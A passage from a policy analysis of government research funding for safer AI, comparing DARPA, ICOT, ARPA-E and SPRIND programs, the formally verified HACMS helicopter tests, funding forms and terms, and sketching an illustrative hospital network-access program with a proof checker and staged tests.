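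If a hybrid beat a purely learned system within a drone's limits on weight and power, that would justify using hybrids on drones, but it would not give the developers of leading models a reason to change their designs. They would need to see the hybrid keep its lead as both systems received more data and computing power, for example ten and then a hundred times as much. If the gap closed, the built-in rules would have been a substitute for data and computing power, as Sutton would predict. CLARA's awards are too small to pay for that comparison, so even if its teams meet every target, the program will not show whether hybrids keep their lead at larger scale.

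## Getting results adopted: what earlier state computing programs show

Japan funded a logic-based computing program forty years before ANSR and CLARA, with about nine times ANSR's budget, and the United States responded with a program that cost more than a billion dollars. Neither changed how companies build computers. Later DARPA programs on verified software, driverless cars and software assistants had clearer results outside the agency. Useful points of comparison are who was supposed to adopt each program's results, what test those results had to pass, and what the computer industry was doing in the meantime.

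### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers usually classified earlier generations of computers by their components, such as vacuum tubes or transistors, but the ministry wanted the fifth to stand out for its ability to reason. A new institute, ICOT, carried out the work with staff borrowed from Japan's computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

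ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core function of future computers. The institute therefore chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The clear-site rule for the landing drone would be a typical line in such a program, and applying it once to a site is one inference step. ICOT designed special machines to perform as many of these steps per second as possible, first with one processor and then with many in parallel.

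The project went well as research. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* credits it with parallel machines that performed 100 million inferences per second, two new programming languages and several applications, including one for legal reasoning, and ranks the work with the best in the world. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) also praises it, for demonstrating that logic can serve as a single framework for designing machines and software together. But both men worked on logic in computing themselves, and a third evaluator, who wrote *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), had spent a year at the institute as a visiting researcher. Tärnlund and Bibel were judging technical achievements, and none of the three evaluations tested whether a company would buy the machines.

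The manufacturers who lent their engineers were the obvious adopters, but they already sold computers that ran their customers' existing software. The special machines also had to compete with ordinary processors, which were improving quickly. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, a special machine that is planned to be ten times faster than they are will have lost its lead after five years of development. Companies like Intel sold so many processors that they could spend far more on each new design than ICOT could. By the early 1990s, workstations and personal computers ran logic programs fast enough that few people needed a special machine.

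ICOT eventually accepted this. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned chronology, in 1993 the ministry paid for a two-year follow-up project that moved ICOT's main language to ordinary Unix computers. The institute gave its software away and closed in March 1995.

The choice of language was a further problem. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, the computer tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. This is awkward with hundreds of processors, because they would have to undo each other's steps. ICOT's languages therefore made the computer commit to a rule as soon as its conditions held. That made parallel programs manageable, but programmers lost the automatic search that had attracted AI researchers to logic.

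### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

American officials used the Japanese project to argue for their own funding. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983. It spent over $1 billion in ten years on chips, computer architecture and AI software, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. DARPA expected that computers thousands of times faster would soon be as important to the armed forces as conventional weapons.

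Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the main history of DARPA's Strategic Computing program. One of the program's central conflicts was between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Kahn thought it foolish to promise particular applications, because nobody could predict which technologies would work. Cooper knew this too, but he also knew Washington would not expand the budget without such promises, so he made them and got the money. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, DARPA offered the Air Force an electronic "associate" for pilots, the Navy battle management software and the Army robotic vehicles.

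Under the plan, new chips would make new computers possible, the computers would run new AI software, and the software would control the robotic vehicle. A delay in any of these technologies therefore held up everything that depended on it, and the military services had no use for an unfinished vehicle. In its first road test in 1985, the vehicle followed an empty road for about a kilometer at walking pace. By 1987 it reached about 20 kilometers an hour, still without having to avoid obstacles. DARPA ended the project soon afterward.

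Some parts of the program lasted. Carnegie Mellon University used its share of the vehicle money to build research vans that it kept improving for years. It also built one of the first systems to recognize continuous speech from people it had not been trained on. The Navy's software reached Pacific Fleet headquarters, where its developers could work alongside the officers who would use it. Thinking Machines, the best-known parallel computer company that DARPA supported, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, but supercomputers made of many ordinary processors became standard.

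Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, concludes from Roland and Shiman's history that results were mixed, perhaps because many of the goals were premature. This is plausible for the vehicle, since Carnegie Mellon's later vans did much better with cheaper and faster computers. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, is harsher and points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money. The comparison is not quite fair, because the web runs on internet protocols that Kahn helped design and DARPA paid for. It does show that a more important development can come from outside the field that receives a large budget.

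### HACMS: a helicopter under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ARIA cites in support of its new direction, had the much narrower goal of making vehicles hard to hack by formally verifying the most important parts of their software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the program's managers, describes how researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. One vehicle in each pair, such as a hobbyist's quadcopter, was open to everybody in the program, while the other, such as Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, was a real product that only its maker's partners could handle. Researchers tried out their tools on the open vehicle, and engineers who knew the product then applied the tools to it.

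DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team and gave them six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and crash the operator's computer. They also gained enough access to the helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

The program ran in three phases of 18 months, and at the end of each the vehicles went back to the red team. In the first phase, researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software and proved some properties of the whole system, including that it would discard any message that did not come from an authorized sender. The new version lacked some of the old one's functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation. The red team again had six weeks and the source code, but failed to get in.

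### How the verified kernel contains an attack

In the second phase, DARPA made the test harder by adding unverified software. Real products contain plenty of it, and their makers can rarely replace it all. The researchers put a camera program running on Linux on the quadcopter. They relied on seL4, the verified operating system core (kernel) that Ammann cites, to isolate the program from everything else.

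seL4 decides which program can use which piece of memory or which device. It does this with capabilities, tokens that name a resource and what their holder may do with it. A camera program that holds no capability for the flight controls cannot touch them. The kernel's developers proved that no program can ever gain more authority than the system's initial policy allows, and that no program can change data that the policy puts out of its reach. The proof covers anything a program might try, including deliberate attacks.

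*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by seL4's developers, explains how Boeing's engineers used this on the helicopter. The helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and controls the camera, originally ran one large program on Linux. The engineers first moved the whole program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the program into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the communication, encryption and mission planning in a language called Ivory, which rules out the memory errors that hackers often exploit. They left the camera software on Linux and expected it to have weaknesses.

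The red team then got administrator rights inside the Linux part, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. After six weeks they had not broken out of it. When they attacked the quadcopter in flight, they destroyed only the camera program. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, and completed its course safely while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer.

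Accounts of the helicopter tests differ. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes an attack with two test pilots at the controls, while the kernel's developers describe an autonomous flight with one safety pilot who did not touch the controls. More importantly, the accounts differ on how much the researchers proved. DARPA says the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", and compares such software to a mathematical proof. But much of this code was written in Ivory, which does not by itself show that a program does its job correctly. The developers say that far from all of the software rested on mathematical proof, and that the link between their theorems and the security of the whole helicopter was still informal.

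The rules also left out attacks on the hardware, radio jamming and, for most of the program, attacks by anyone with physical access. One red team's failure in six weeks is strong evidence that the system was secure, though not proof. The same method of attack had worked on the original vehicles, and the hackers later started from inside the system.

### What the proof cost and who uses it now

Fisher and colleagues put the work on seL4 at 22 person-years, somewhat less than the total Ammann cites. Designing and writing the code took two, proving it correct took 11 and developing the tools took nine. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines. One stage of the original proof revealed 160 errors in the code, of which testing and other checks had found only 16.

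Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years and thinks a second attempt would take fewer than ten. It compares this with conventional high-level security certification, which by a rule of thumb costs $1,000 per line, or about $8.7 million for seL4, and gives less assurance. On these figures, the proof was cheaper if a person-year cost less than about $350,000. That is a good argument for aircraft makers, who have to certify their software anyway, but most software companies pay for neither certification nor proof.

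Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. The kernel's developers once changed less than 5 percent of its code, which affected how capabilities worked, and redoing the proof took about a person-year. HACMS avoided much of this work by verifying a small piece that many systems could reuse. Fisher and colleagues recommend that others do the same, and that they write the code and its proof together instead of verifying old code.

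An Australian team finished the first proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009 with money from the Australian government, and Fisher and colleagues say that its existence was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. DARPA's contribution was to show that the kernel could protect a real aircraft. *seL4 Deployments & seL4 Research at TS* (Heiser, 2024) lists what followed, including two more DARPA programs, money from the UK's cybersecurity agency and a foundation that looks after the kernel. Heiser leads the work on seL4, so he has an interest in this history, but the dates support his account. Collins Aerospace (2025), a company in one of the later DARPA programs, has since built seL4 into software for managing aircraft missions.

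Most of these users were still spending public money. The best evidence of uptake is the Chinese carmaker NIO, which started experimenting with seL4 in 2021 with two or three people and later had about 40 working on it. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) reports that mass production of the first car with the resulting system, the ONVO L60, began in September 2024. The car uses seL4 to control body functions such as doors and windows, but not yet for driving. NIO's engineers had to write much of what an ordinary operating system includes, and Qu complains of a shortage of developers who know such systems. By then, NIO had its family of operating systems in more than 600,000 vehicles, but most of them run versions without seL4.

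The armed forces have adopted verified software more slowly than the helicopter's success might suggest. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, so that companies would learn to produce them and then apply that skill to civilian products such as pacemakers. Eight years after the flight, DARPA was still urging the Department of Defense to act quickly. DARPA admitted that verified software had until recently been too complex to spread among defense contractors, and that the tools were less polished than ordinary ones.

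### The driverless-car races

For driverless cars, DARPA offered a prize and let anyone compete. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert for $1 million. Carnegie Mellon's went the farthest, a little over seven miles of the 142-mile course. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's won the prize in just under seven hours. In November 2007, six teams completed a course through a mock city while obeying traffic rules, and Carnegie Mellon won.

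DARPA intended its driverless-vehicle races to serve the armed forces. Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015, but the military fell far short. Google took up the work instead. In 2009 it started a driverless-car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and hired Chris Urmson, a leader of Carnegie Mellon's. The project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers without a driver. The races also led David Hall, an inventor who had entered his own vehicle, to build a spinning laser sensor, which his company sold to most of the teams that finished in 2007.

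Research on driverless cars began before these DARPA races. Ernst Dickmanns had been testing them on German highways since the 1980s, later with support from a large European program. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for about 98 percent of a drive across the United States, while people worked the pedals. Strategic Computing had funded the Carnegie Mellon group, so part of the failed Army project contributed to the later success. The races brought the best teams together when sensors and computers had become good enough, and Google could see from the public results whom to hire. Without the races, Google might still have started a project, but probably later and with other people.

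### PAL and Siri

DARPA ran the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program from 2003 to 2008 to build software that would help military staff with meetings, email and planning, and would improve by watching them work. The largest project, at SRI International, received about $150 million and involved more than 20 other institutions. Each year, evaluators compared the assistant with a version that had not been allowed to learn.

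At the end of 2007 SRI set up a company called Siri. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later. DARPA presents Siri as a product of PAL, and the connection is real, because Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, had been the chief engineer of SRI's project.

DARPA's PAL program can fairly be called one source of Siri, but there were others. In the 1990s, well before PAL, Cheyer and his colleagues had built software that coordinated many small programs to carry out a spoken request. SRI had also worked with telephone companies on assistants for mobile phones. The first Siri handled a limited range of requests, such as finding a restaurant, and passed them on to websites. It used another company's speech recognition and did little of the long-term learning that PAL was set up to study. DARPA paid for people and experience that Siri needed, but it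 took private investors and the iPhone to turn them into a product.

### The cases compared

| Program | Intended adopter | Test | The market meanwhile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japanese computer makers | Working prototypes, judged by invited experts | Ordinary processors improved faster than special ones | No commercial success; free software |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Army, Navy and Air Force | Demonstrations of planned applications | Cheap workstations spread; demand for AI software fell | Most applications dropped; some research survived |
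| HACMS, 2012–2017 | Makers of military vehicles | Red team with source code and access to one part | Hackers were taking control of cars and other devices | Later military projects; part of a mass-produced car |
| Grand Challenges, 2004–2007 | US military | Finish the course | Sensors and computers got better and cheaper | Google's project, now Waymo; laser sensors |
| PAL, 2003–2008 | Military staff | Yearly comparison with a version that had not learned | Smartphones created a use for assistants | Siri, bought by Apple |

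The successes all worked with what their eventual adopters already had. Boeing could keep its camera software and Linux, and the racing teams bolted sensors and computers onto ordinary cars. Siri was an app on a phone that millions of people owned. A company adopting ICOT's machines would have had to replace its computers, its programming language and most of its software at once.

People also seem to have mattered more than documents in getting results adopted. Google hired the leaders of the winning teams, and SRI's chief engineer left to start Siri. In HACMS, Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, so they knew how to repeat it. Explainable AI, by contrast, handed over a toolkit. But ICOT's engineers also returned to their companies, and this did not persuade the companies to build the machines. Trained people are not enough if their employers have no use for what they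 learned.

The tests worked best where an outsider could understand the result without trusting the agency. Anyone could see which car reached the finish line. The red team's failure was almost as easy to understand, especially since the same team had succeeded before. PAL is an exception, because Apple bought a working app and probably did not care about the yearly tests.

Planners of the successful programs were no better than planners of the others at predicting who would adopt the results. DARPA meant the races and PAL to serve the military, but Google and Apple took up the results. This weakens the explanation that Explainable AI had little uptake because DARPA had not named an office to receive it. A named recipient may help, but Strategic Computing had one in each armed service, yet the Air Force and the Army did not get what they were promised.

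### What five cases cannot prove

These five programs are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous. DARPA has run hundreds of others, including some little-remembered ones that had hard tests and clear customers. Statistical studies of research agencies can compare many more projects. With only five, almost any feature can look like the cause of success. For example, the three successes all began after 2000, when computers were far faster and the internet was widespread, while the two disappointments began in the early 1980s. A race for driverless cars in 1985 might have failed however well DARPA had designed it.

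The programs also had different aims, so their results are hard to compare. Strategic Computing trained many researchers whose later work nobody has traced, while the claims about Siri and Waymo rest on a few well-known careers. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programs, so it is also hard to tell how much they changed.

With these limits in mind, the successful programs mostly gave industry more of what it already wanted. Carmakers had been adding driver assistance for years, and phone companies wanted voice control. HACMS came closest to promoting a different way of building software, but it succeeded by leaving most of the old software in place. Only the Fifth Generation project set out to displace the dominant approach, and it failed even though its engineers built what they had promised. This record is more encouraging for AI programs that build checks around existing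 models than for those that develop new architectures.

An older DARPA project shows that a new design can displace an established one. In the 1960s, when telephone companies used a dedicated line for each connection, the agency began funding networks that cut messages into small packets. The internet eventually replaced much of what those companies had built, but this took decades. It also helped that the Department of Defense controlled the original network, which gave it an authority it lacks over AI. It could require the computers on that network to switch to the new internet protocols on January 1, 1983.

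## Setting the size, form and terms of a new program

No agency today has the control over companies' AI training computers that the Department of Defense had over its network in 1983. An official planning a new program can decide only how much to spend, how to distribute the money, how closely to manage the teams and what to ask of the people who might use the results.

### How much to spend

ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI looks tiny next to industry spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a total that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. That averages $82.8 million an hour. At $1.35 to the pound, the program's budget is $79.7 million, or about 58 minutes of that spending.

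The comparison is not very informative, because capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and much of it serves cloud customers, search and advertising. A funder would learn more from what the companies spend on making models readable or verifiable, but they do not publish this. Research results are also easy to copy, so a finding that cost £1 million can change how a company uses equipment worth billions.

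Start-ups that want to build leading models are a closer comparison. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion in its first funding round, and Ineffable Intelligence in London raised $1.1 billion, according to Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND, 2026). The whole budget for Safeguarded AI is about 8 percent of AMI's first round, and a program of that size cannot train a rival to the leading models.

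A program's budget can pay for people, tests and tools. If a researcher costs £200,000 a year, including overheads and computing, £59 million would fund 295 person-years, or about 74 people for four years. The verified seL4 kernel took about 25 person-years, so the same money would cover nearly 12 projects of that size.

Energy research gives a rough idea of what to expect from many small awards. Since 2009, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 companies, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. That is about $2.5 million per project and one company for every ten projects. At that rate, £59 million would pay for about 32 projects and produce about three companies, though AI and energy differ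 enough that these figures are only a guide.

A small budget also adds more research when it goes to small recipients. Goldstein et al. (2020), a study of energy start-ups, cites research on British firms in which small firms raised their own research spending when they received grants and tax credits, while larger firms lowered theirs. A grant to a university group or a start-up therefore probably adds research, while a grant to a leading AI company may replace money the company would have spent anyway.

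### Grants, prizes and new laboratories

A directed program like XAI is one of several ways to fund research. The others can be cheaper to run, and governments are now trying them for AI.

| Example | Form | Money | Typical award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, UK | Open grants | £27m | £50,000 to £1m, plus computing |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | Open grants | $10.9m | About $1m |
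| Next Frontier AI Challenge, Germany | Staged competition | €125m | €3m, rising to €26.5m for the finalists |
| Safeguarded AI, UK | Directed program | £59m | Varies by technical area |

With open grants, the funder names a broad area and researchers choose the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. If those projects received the whole fund, the average grant would be £450,000.

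The fund described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries, and for ways to design systems that do not try. The second request, which concerns the design of the AI itself, is unusual for a public grant scheme. But a team with £1 million cannot test a new design at the scale of a leading model, and 60 teams working on separate questions have no common test. The grants are also too recent to judge their results.

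An earlier program at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had an aim close to ARIA's. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), issued in partnership with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, called for proposals for learning systems whose safety researchers could ensure "with high levels of confidence". Cooper (2024) reported that 11 projects would share $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward the program, so a private foundation may have covered a good part of the cost. NSF has since archived the call. Nobody has to take the work further when the grants end, which is normal for open grants but a serious weakness if the aim is to change how companies build AI.

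A prize pays for a result and leaves the method to the entrants, as in DARPA's driverless-car races. A prize works when anyone can recognize the result and entrants can afford to compete. Few people could afford to develop a new kind of large AI model in the hope of winning a prize, so SPRIND pays the contestants in advance and drops some of them at each stage.

Ten teams began work in July 2026 with up to €3 million each. In February 2027 a jury will choose up to six to receive another €8 million each, and up to three of those will later receive €15.5 million each. If every place is filled, the stages cost €30 million, €48 million and €46.5 million, a total of €124.5 million from a budget of €125 million. SPRIND takes no shares in the companies and promises to help each of the three winners raise €1 billion in autumn 2028.

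Applicants to SPRIND's competition had to promise a tenfold improvement on at least one important measure. SPRIND's examples are data efficiency, energy use and the ability to learn continuously, none of which concerns safety. *The Vision* (SPRIND, 2026) also rules out incremental improvements to existing architectures. The competition shows that a government will pay for rival designs to compete with American and Chinese companies. An agency focused on safety could keep the competition's stages and change the entry requirement, for example to a tenfold cut in the planted faults that outside inspectors fail to find.

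Later funding would still be a problem for such an agency. The state's €26.5 million is less than 3 percent of the €1 billion that each winner is supposed to raise next, and most investors will ask whether the model sells. A readable model that sells no better than an opaque one would probably lose its funding at that point.

The remaining form is a new laboratory. Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) argues for a portfolio of independent research organizations. It argues that federal funders avoid risk even when Congress tells them to fund innovative work, and that research goes better when the people who design it also control the money. It cites Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, who thinks this control is a big part of why the ARPA model works. But DARPA delegates this control inside the government, so her point supports giving program managers freedom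 more than founding laboratories.

Continuity is a better reason to found a laboratory. A laboratory can maintain software for ten years and keep dangerous results secure, which two-year contracts cannot do. ARIA wanted such an organization before it cancelled its machine learning competition. The £18 million award would have paid for about 30 people for three years at the cost assumed above, and they could have earned far more at a leading AI company. A laboratory is also harder to close than a contract is to end, because closing it means dismissing its staff.

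### What studies of the ARPA model found

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, recommends the ARPA model for research with a practical mission, on a technology near the bottom of its S-curve, in a field where good ideas have trouble reaching investors and users. On an S-curve, a technology's performance improves slowly while few people work on it, then quickly, and then levels off as the easy gains run out.

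Large pretrained networks are a poor subject by this standard, because companies already spend heavily on them. Readable designs fit better, since few people have tried them at scale. Tools for proving software correct are harder to judge, because they were probably at an early stage when ARIA planned Safeguarded AI but have attracted more private investment since.

Most of the numbers on how the model works come from ARPA-E, which let Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney study its internal records. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score each proposal but lets its program directors decide which to recommend. Their 2024 paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compares the directors' choices between 2009 and 2015 with those a strict ranking by score would have produced. About half of the funded projects would not have been funded under the ranking. Directors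 tended to choose proposals that the experts called "creative" and proposals that the experts disagreed about, especially if at least one expert was enthusiastic.

These projects did as well on average as the others on short-term measures. This is good evidence that letting one person choose projects does no harm in the first few years, but not that it finds more breakthroughs, which take longer to appear. Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

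Managers in the ARPA model can stop a project early, but at ARPA-E they seldom do. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review for Congress by a scientific advisory body, reports that the agency ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. The same chapter also gives the number of completed projects as 234, and if all 25 were among those, the share would be 11 percent. An earlier count in Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* was 18 out of 362.

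Directors change projects much more often than they end them. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained half a year and $200,000. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors made these changes more in response to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that directors shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This may be because directors identified the weak projects or because the cuts damaged them.

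Each quarter, directors rate every project green, yellow or red. Of the projects rated red, 66 percent were still red the next quarter, 29 percent had moved to yellow and 5 percent to green. At these rates, a rule that ended any project after two red quarters in a row would stop about two thirds of the projects that turned red, and about a third of those would otherwise have improved by the following quarter.

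This estimate assumes that a project's chance of recovery does not depend on how long it has been red, and some ratings may improve only because the director relaxed a milestone. Still, it suggests giving a struggling team some time before stopping its project. The National Academies add that a project can have a bad quarter for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as the illness of its lead researcher.

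The review also found no sign that changing directors harmed projects, although 70 percent of projects did so at least once. That is reassuring for agencies that limit their directors to a few years.

A second review, which ARPA-E paid for, came out in August 2026. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports that companies with ARPA-E awards later received more patents and funding than applicants the agency rejected. Grist puts the later funding at more than $20 billion, on an investment of $4 billion, and says that about 40 percent of grants led other companies to pursue the same technology. The agency presumably rejected some applicants because they were weaker, so the awards did not cause the whole difference.

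The reviewers want Congress to raise the annual budget from about $40 million to $120 million for a program that helps earlier winners prepare their technology for the market. Few other funders support energy companies at that stage. A program for AI designs should therefore expect a funding gap after the prototype too, and set aside some money to help fill it.

The wording of the call also affects who applies and what happens afterward. For a time, the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition at once for its research awards to small companies. In one, it specified the technology it wanted, and in the other, it asked companies to suggest something it could use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared companies that narrowly won each kind of award with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital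 by about five percentage points, against an average of about 8 percent, and made later military contracts more likely. Awards for a specified technology had neither benefit, though their winners were more likely to win further awards of the same kind.

Open awards brought in younger companies with civilian products, so the study is most relevant to a funder who wants new applicants. The study does not show that a program should have no goal. A funder could specify what it wants, such as a proof that a network blocks stolen laptops, and let applicants choose the technology.

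### Terms that make adoption more likely

To influence the leading models, a funder needs the companies that build them to try its results, and it can encourage this by making them partners. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Companies that have paid for research are more likely to read it, but they may also steer it toward questions that suit the models they already sell.

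A program could ask each partner company to promise to try, on one of its current models, any method that passed the program's tests, and to publish the result even if the method failed. This promise would be more useful than money from the partner. The funder would choose the projects, and the partner would get no public money. Keeping the promise would take a few engineers' time and would create the record of uptake that XAI never had.

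A shared benchmark can influence companies that refuse to be partners. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the best rival, and most of the field switched to deep networks soon afterward. The contest had this influence because researchers already wanted to win it.

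Developers have no similar reason to compete on readability alone, so a benchmark should combine it with something they want. The evaluator could set a hard task, such as finding flaws in software, hide faults in each system entered, and give outside inspectors a week to find them. A system's score would depend on its performance and the share of its faults the inspectors found. Developers could enter opaque models with any explanation tools they liked. The evaluator would need new tasks each year, since developers would otherwise train for the old ones.

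A government can also promise in advance to buy a product. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, at a set price, from any company whose vaccine qualified. Companies started supplying them the next year. Those vaccines were already close to completion, so the case shows that a promised purchase can bring a nearly finished product to market. It is weaker evidence that such a promise can start research on a new kind of AI.

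The government has to base the purchase on a property that an evaluator can test, or the contract will go to the supplier with the best sales team. Even then, a company might build a special version for the government and leave its main models unchanged. It will change the main models only if that is cheaper than keeping two versions.

Programs should also involve the first user early. Naming one, as Strategic Computing did, is not enough. In the Air Force's open competitions, a company had to find a unit that would sign on as its customer before it could win a larger second award. With this requirement, the funder finds out whether any office will sign while the awards are still small. A signature is more convincing when the office contributes some of its own staff or budget.

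### Why a better design can lose

All these terms assume that a good design will do well once people try it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that ideas in computing often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the theory by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train large networks. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which the networks needed. She recalls that in 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that learned to recognize cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

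Suppose a readable design needs half as many steps as a standard network, but its steps involve following rules, which today's AI chips do ten times more slowly than multiplication. The readable design then costs five times as much to run. Few companies will use it, so nobody writes faster software for it, and chip makers have no reason to support it. Someone who looked only at cost would conclude that the design was inferior.

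A funder can respond by comparing the number of steps as well as the cost, and by paying programmers to adapt promising designs to standard chips. Building new chips is riskier, as Japan's Fifth Generation project showed. Hooker's argument could be used to excuse any losing design, but one that still loses after good engineers have adapted it to the available hardware has probably lost for reasons other than hardware.

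### Rival designs, shared tools or the market

Funders disagree about whether the state should pay for a rival paradigm, and SPRIND thinks it should. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026), the agency tells applicants to leap to the next architecture instead of trying to catch up with OpenAI. Jano Costard, who runs its competitions, argues that Europe would stay five years behind if it copied what the leading laboratories did five years ago.

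The hardware lottery strengthens this argument, because companies that use the same chips and software tend to explore the same designs. But private investors back some alternatives. AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded to build models that predict how the world behaves, raised its $1 billion without a state competition. Investors choose such companies for what their AI might be able to do, so the case for public money is stronger for designs whose main advantage is that people can read or verify them.

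ARIA pays for shared tools instead of a rival design. A proof checker or a good set of tests stays useful if the paradigm changes, and it costs far less than a competitive model. But tools don't change the models themselves. A company could train its next model without them, and if it wants them, it can usually afford to build its own.

Others would leave the choice to the market. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by 93 percent, saying that the "private sector is better positioned" to advance disruptive energy research, as Inside Climate News reported. The same argument applies to AI, where companies know their models better than any official does and can change plans faster than a four-year program. But a company does not bear all the harm its AI causes, and it has little reason to share what it learns about safety with competitors. Its spending on safety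 also depends on its legal liability and its customers' demands, both of which governments influence.

A program's budget largely determines what it can aim for. With £59 million, a funder can build tools and tests that many people will use, and pay a few teams to find out whether a readable design improves as fast as an opaque one when both get more computing power. If it did, the funder could not afford to develop the design further. A government should promise a rival paradigm only if it is prepared to spend billions or persuade investors to do so.

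### An illustrative program and how it would fail

Suppose a government sets aside £60 million over four years for AI agents that manage access to hospital computer networks. Staff change wards and contractors come and go, and each time somebody has to update which devices can reach which records. In this program, an AI agent drafts the update, and a small checker accepts it only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the hospital's written access policy. Any kind of model can do the drafting, but two of the first eight places go to teams with readable models.

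| Months | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Write the access policy with the hospitals and test models already on sale | £3m |
| 7–18 | Eight teams at £1.5m each | £12m |
| 19–33 | Four teams at £4m each | £16m |
| 34–48 | Two teams at £6m each, with live trials | £12m |
| 1–48 | Independent evaluator and red team | £7m |
| After 48 | Maintenance of the checker and the policy | £4m |
| After 48 | First purchase | £6m |

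The first buyer is a group of hospitals, which lends the program two network engineers and gives it 5,000 past requests with the names removed. The hospitals have until month 18 to sign a purchase agreement. If they do not sign by then, the second stage does not start, and the program will have spent about £17 million, or 28 percent of its budget. The £6 million for the first purchase can go to any supplier that passes the final test, including a leading AI company that took no money from the program.

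In month 18, each system handles 1,000 requests it has not seen before and has to complete at least 60 percent without help. The evaluator also hides ten faults in each team's copy of the access policy, and the hospitals' engineers have to find at least seven with the team's tools. In month 33, the required completion rate rises to 80 percent, and a red team with the source code gets six weeks to try to reach patient records. The last test is six months of use in three hospitals, at a lower cost per request than the hospitals pay now.

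A team that fails a test gets three months to try again and leaves the program after a second failure. The readable models may score up to ten points below the first pass mark, but only if they match the opaque ones when both get ten times as much computing.

At each stage, the evaluator also tests the best model on sale that week, connected to the same checker. If that model scores within five points of the best of the funded teams, all development awards end and the remaining money goes to tests, maintenance and the purchase. The evaluator applies this rule because a program manager may find it hard to declare her own idea unnecessary.

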